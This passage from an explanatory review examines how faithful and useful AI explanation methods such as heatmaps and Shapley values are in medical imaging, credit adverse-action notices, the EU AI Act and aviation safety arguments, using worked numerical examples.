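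Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is suitable for clinical use. The knee results strongly support this, since no method did better than random. But comparing scores between the tasks exaggerates how much the methods' performance differed. In their example for one knee network, random removal gave an average AUC of 0.70 to 0.75, so a heatmap that immediately reduced the network to guessing would have scored only about 0.20 to 0.25. On the brain scans, several methods clearly found areas that mattered to the network. They fail the truthfulness criterion mainly because they didn't find such areas on both tasks.

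The measure for the artificial tumours doesn't penalise attribution on the wrong type of scan. It calculates the share of attribution inside the tumour separately for each type of scan, then averages these shares, weighting each by the scan's true importance. Here T1C has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. A heatmap with 1 point of attribution on T1C, all inside the tumour, and 99 points on FLAIR would therefore get a perfect score, although almost all its attribution is on the wrong scan. Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.49 shows only that about half of its attribution on the T1C scan fell inside the tumour.

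Guided Backpropagation's lead is also a reason to run the randomisation and class checks, which Jin and colleagues didn't include. In earlier tests, the method's heatmaps hardly depended on a network's last layers or on the class. It may locate a tumour well without showing why the network chose a high grade over a low one.

A separate test compared each heatmap's ranking of the scan types with a ranking based on their contribution to the network's performance. On the knee task, the average rank correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.35. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because the performance ranking is calculated over a whole dataset. The network may rely on a different type of scan for an individual patient, in which case a faithful heatmap would differ from the overall ranking.

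### Can a doctor use plausibility to spot errors?

To test informative plausibility, Jin and colleagues compared plausibility scores for correct and incorrect predictions. Occlusion showed the clearest difference on the brain scans, with a median of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for incorrect ones. But the two groups overlapped widely, so a doctor who saw a score of 0.4 couldn't tell whether the prediction was correct. High-grade tumours also got higher scores than low-grade ones, which accounted for some of the difference between correct and incorrect predictions. On the knee task, no method gave significantly higher scores to correct predictions.

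The correlation between plausibility and the brain network's predicted probability ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, depending on the method. It is of limited use to a doctor, who can read the probability directly.

Doctors may not agree on which explanations look plausible. In a study with 30 neurosurgeons, the agreement between their ratings of heatmap quality was 0.53 (Krippendorff's alpha), below the usual minimum of 0.67. Even highlighted areas that matched medical knowledge confused the surgeons, because a heatmap shows a location but not what is abnormal there.

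### Reporting guidelines for medical AI

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents a 44-item checklist that 72 volunteers helped to revise. Item 31 requires authors to describe any methods they used to explain or interpret the model. The entry in an earlier edition also mentioned how authors validated those methods, and it makes sense to report this whichever edition a journal uses.

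Tejani and colleagues also recommend the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth", because medical labels can be uncertain. This is good advice for heatmap studies too, because a radiologist's outline is a reference standard for the location of disease but doesn't show what the network used.

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, has no separate item on explanations. A study can therefore follow it completely without reporting whether its heatmaps are faithful.

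*FUTURE-AI* (2021) makes explainability one of its principles for trustworthy AI in medical imaging. Its example is a model that should base its diagnosis on the patient, not on a ruler in the image. A 2025 version recommends that developers define the need for explanations with end users and then evaluate the explanations. Of the three guidelines, it comes closest to requiring evidence that explanations are useful.

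Few studies provide such evidence. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, of which 193 had validated their explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative measures. Another 74 used mixed methods, which may also include quantitative measures. In brain imaging, *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* (Hafeez, Memon and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers paid more attention to accuracy than to whether explanations were authentic or useful. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis* (Omarov, 2026) notes that explainability often means showing a heatmap without testing its stability, faithfulness or clinical utility.

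### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons" in an adverse action notice. The duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices are meant to discourage discrimination by forcing lenders to state their grounds, and to help applicants correct errors or improve a later application.

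The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Giving a reason that the model didn't use therefore violates the requirement, even if the applicant finds it convincing. The lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method for selecting reasons.

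Recent rule changes have left this duty in place. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. In April 2026, it published a final rule that removed the "effects test", a way of establishing discrimination from a policy's results, from Regulation B. The rule kept the notification requirement and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

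### One bank's proposed procedure

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues analysed the procedure in 2026. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
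3. Calculate the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's, using the log-odds of default.
4. Divide that difference among the factors with Shapley values.
5. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation would. The procedure therefore implies a particular test of faithfulness, and they ask which parts of that test the law supports.

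The law supports some reference profiles better than others. The official interpretation gives one example that compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. This comparison also suits the notice's educational purpose, since applicants want to know where they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

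The choice can change the main reason. In an imaginary model, each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) adds 0.02 to the log-odds of default, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.1. An applicant uses 90% of their credit and has a three-year history.

| Reference profile | Share due to utilisation | Share due to history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
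| Just approved: 40% utilisation, 7 years | 1.0 | 0.4 | High utilisation |
| Very favourable: 30% utilisation, 23 years | 1.2 | 2.0 | Short history |

Both calculations are correct, but the first is a better answer to the applicant's question. From the second, the applicant would conclude that a short history was the main problem, although people with only four more years of history get approved.

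A reference near the pass mark still leaves the lender some choices. For example, which approved profile is closest depends on how the lender weighs a year of credit history against a percentage point of utilisation. The lender should fix that weighting in advance and check whether reasonable alternatives would change the notice.

### What the credit rules leave open

The law gives less guidance on factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation. These two factors add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

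| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payment and the inquiries, although correcting the utilisation figure would help the applicant more than correcting either of them. If the applicant was 3.5 points above the limit, that correction alone would turn the refusal into an approval. But the notice would give the applicant no reason to check whether the figure was wrong.

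Ranking factors by the effect of changing them one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If either a short history or high utilisation alone were enough to add the 4 points, both would get a value of zero and neither would appear in the notice.

The law therefore doesn't settle which ranking to use. A lender could calculate both rankings and review the applications where they differ. It could also test whether improving each pair of factors together has a much larger effect than improving them separately. These checks would identify the notices for which the choice of ranking matters, but they wouldn't determine which reasons count as principal.

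Their analysis also assumes that the model alone makes the decision. *A Checklist for Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (van den Berg, van der Haas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch lender, Floryn, where underwriters decide on business loan applications and a model predicts whether they will accept them. Sales officers see SHAP values for the prediction and can discuss them with the applicant. Those values may accurately explain the prediction, but an underwriter may reject the application for other reasons. Such a lender needs to record the underwriter's reasons as well.

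The checklist by van den Berg and colleagues links decisions about explanations to the stages of building and running an AI system. It draws on published literature and 15 interviews at Floryn and the bank De Volksbank. It can help lenders decide early who needs which explanation, but they still have to test whether the explanations are accurate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers and users of "high-risk" systems. Fotopoulos notes that these include AI in medical products for diagnosing cancer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk.

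Three articles bear directly on explanations:

- Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override it.
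- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including many credit decisions. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a heatmap, Shapley values or any particular faithfulness test. A provider could meet Article 13 partly with clear instructions and well-calibrated probabilities. If it also supplies attributions to help users interpret the output, inaccurate ones would undermine the article's purpose. Article 14 makes tests that include wrong predictions especially relevant, because an explanation that increases over-reliance weakens human oversight.

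Under the Act as adopted, most duties for high-risk AI were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, so providers should check the current text for the date that applies to them.

### European aviation guidance

The EU has to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation safety rules, but the requirements don't apply directly to certified aviation products. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team.

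EASA describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, about how a system produces its results. It distinguishes engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need explanations during development or after an event, from pilots and air traffic controllers, who need them during operation.

This distinction affects which methods are practical. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, sampling Shapley values took about 37 minutes for one brain scan, which would be acceptable for an accident investigator but too slow for a pilot. A simple warning that the system is uncertain may also help a pilot more than a heatmap that takes several seconds to interpret.

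The 2024 guidance isn't binding. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material for trustworthy AI in aviation. A manufacturer should agree with the agency on which text applies to its project before planning the tests.

### What an attribution can add to a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives the evidence for each step. Attributions can contribute by revealing faults. Suppose the attributions for a camera-based runway detector repeatedly highlight a service road beside the runway. Engineers can remove the road from the images and see whether the detector fails. If it does, they have found a specific hazard, since the detector may also fail at airports without such a road.

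Attributions can't show that no such faults remain. Suppose engineers examine 300 randomly chosen heatmaps and find nothing wrong. Even if they would always recognise a fault, it could affect up to 1% of images (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If they would recognise it in only half of the affected heatmaps, the limit rises to 2%. To show that a fault affects fewer than one in a million images, they would need about 3 million fault-free heatmaps, and the fault would have to be visible in the heatmap of every image it affected.

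The sample also has to represent the conditions in which the system will operate. If none of the test images contain a shadow that confuses the detector, no heatmap can highlight it. A faithful heatmap can also look normal when the system is wrong, because the detector may use the correct runway markings and still misjudge their position.

| Claim in the safety argument | What attributions contribute | What else it requires |
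|---|---|---|
| "The detector relied on the road in these images." | They suggest which area to test | Removing the road and measuring the effect |
| "We have fixed that fault." | They show whether the road still receives attribution | Performance on new images with and without the road |
| "The detector has no other shortcuts." | They can disprove it by revealing one | A bound on failures under defined operating conditions, from other tests |
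| "The pilot will notice when the detector is wrong." | They may give the pilot a warning sign | A study with pilots that includes wrong detections |

The last claim needs particular care because explanations can make people trust a wrong output. Suppose a detector makes one error in 1,000 landings and, without an explanation, pilots catch half of its errors. They miss one error in every 2,000 landings. If a reassuring heatmap reduces the share they catch to 40%, they miss one in about every 1,670. The safety argument should therefore treat the explanation as a part of the system that can fail.
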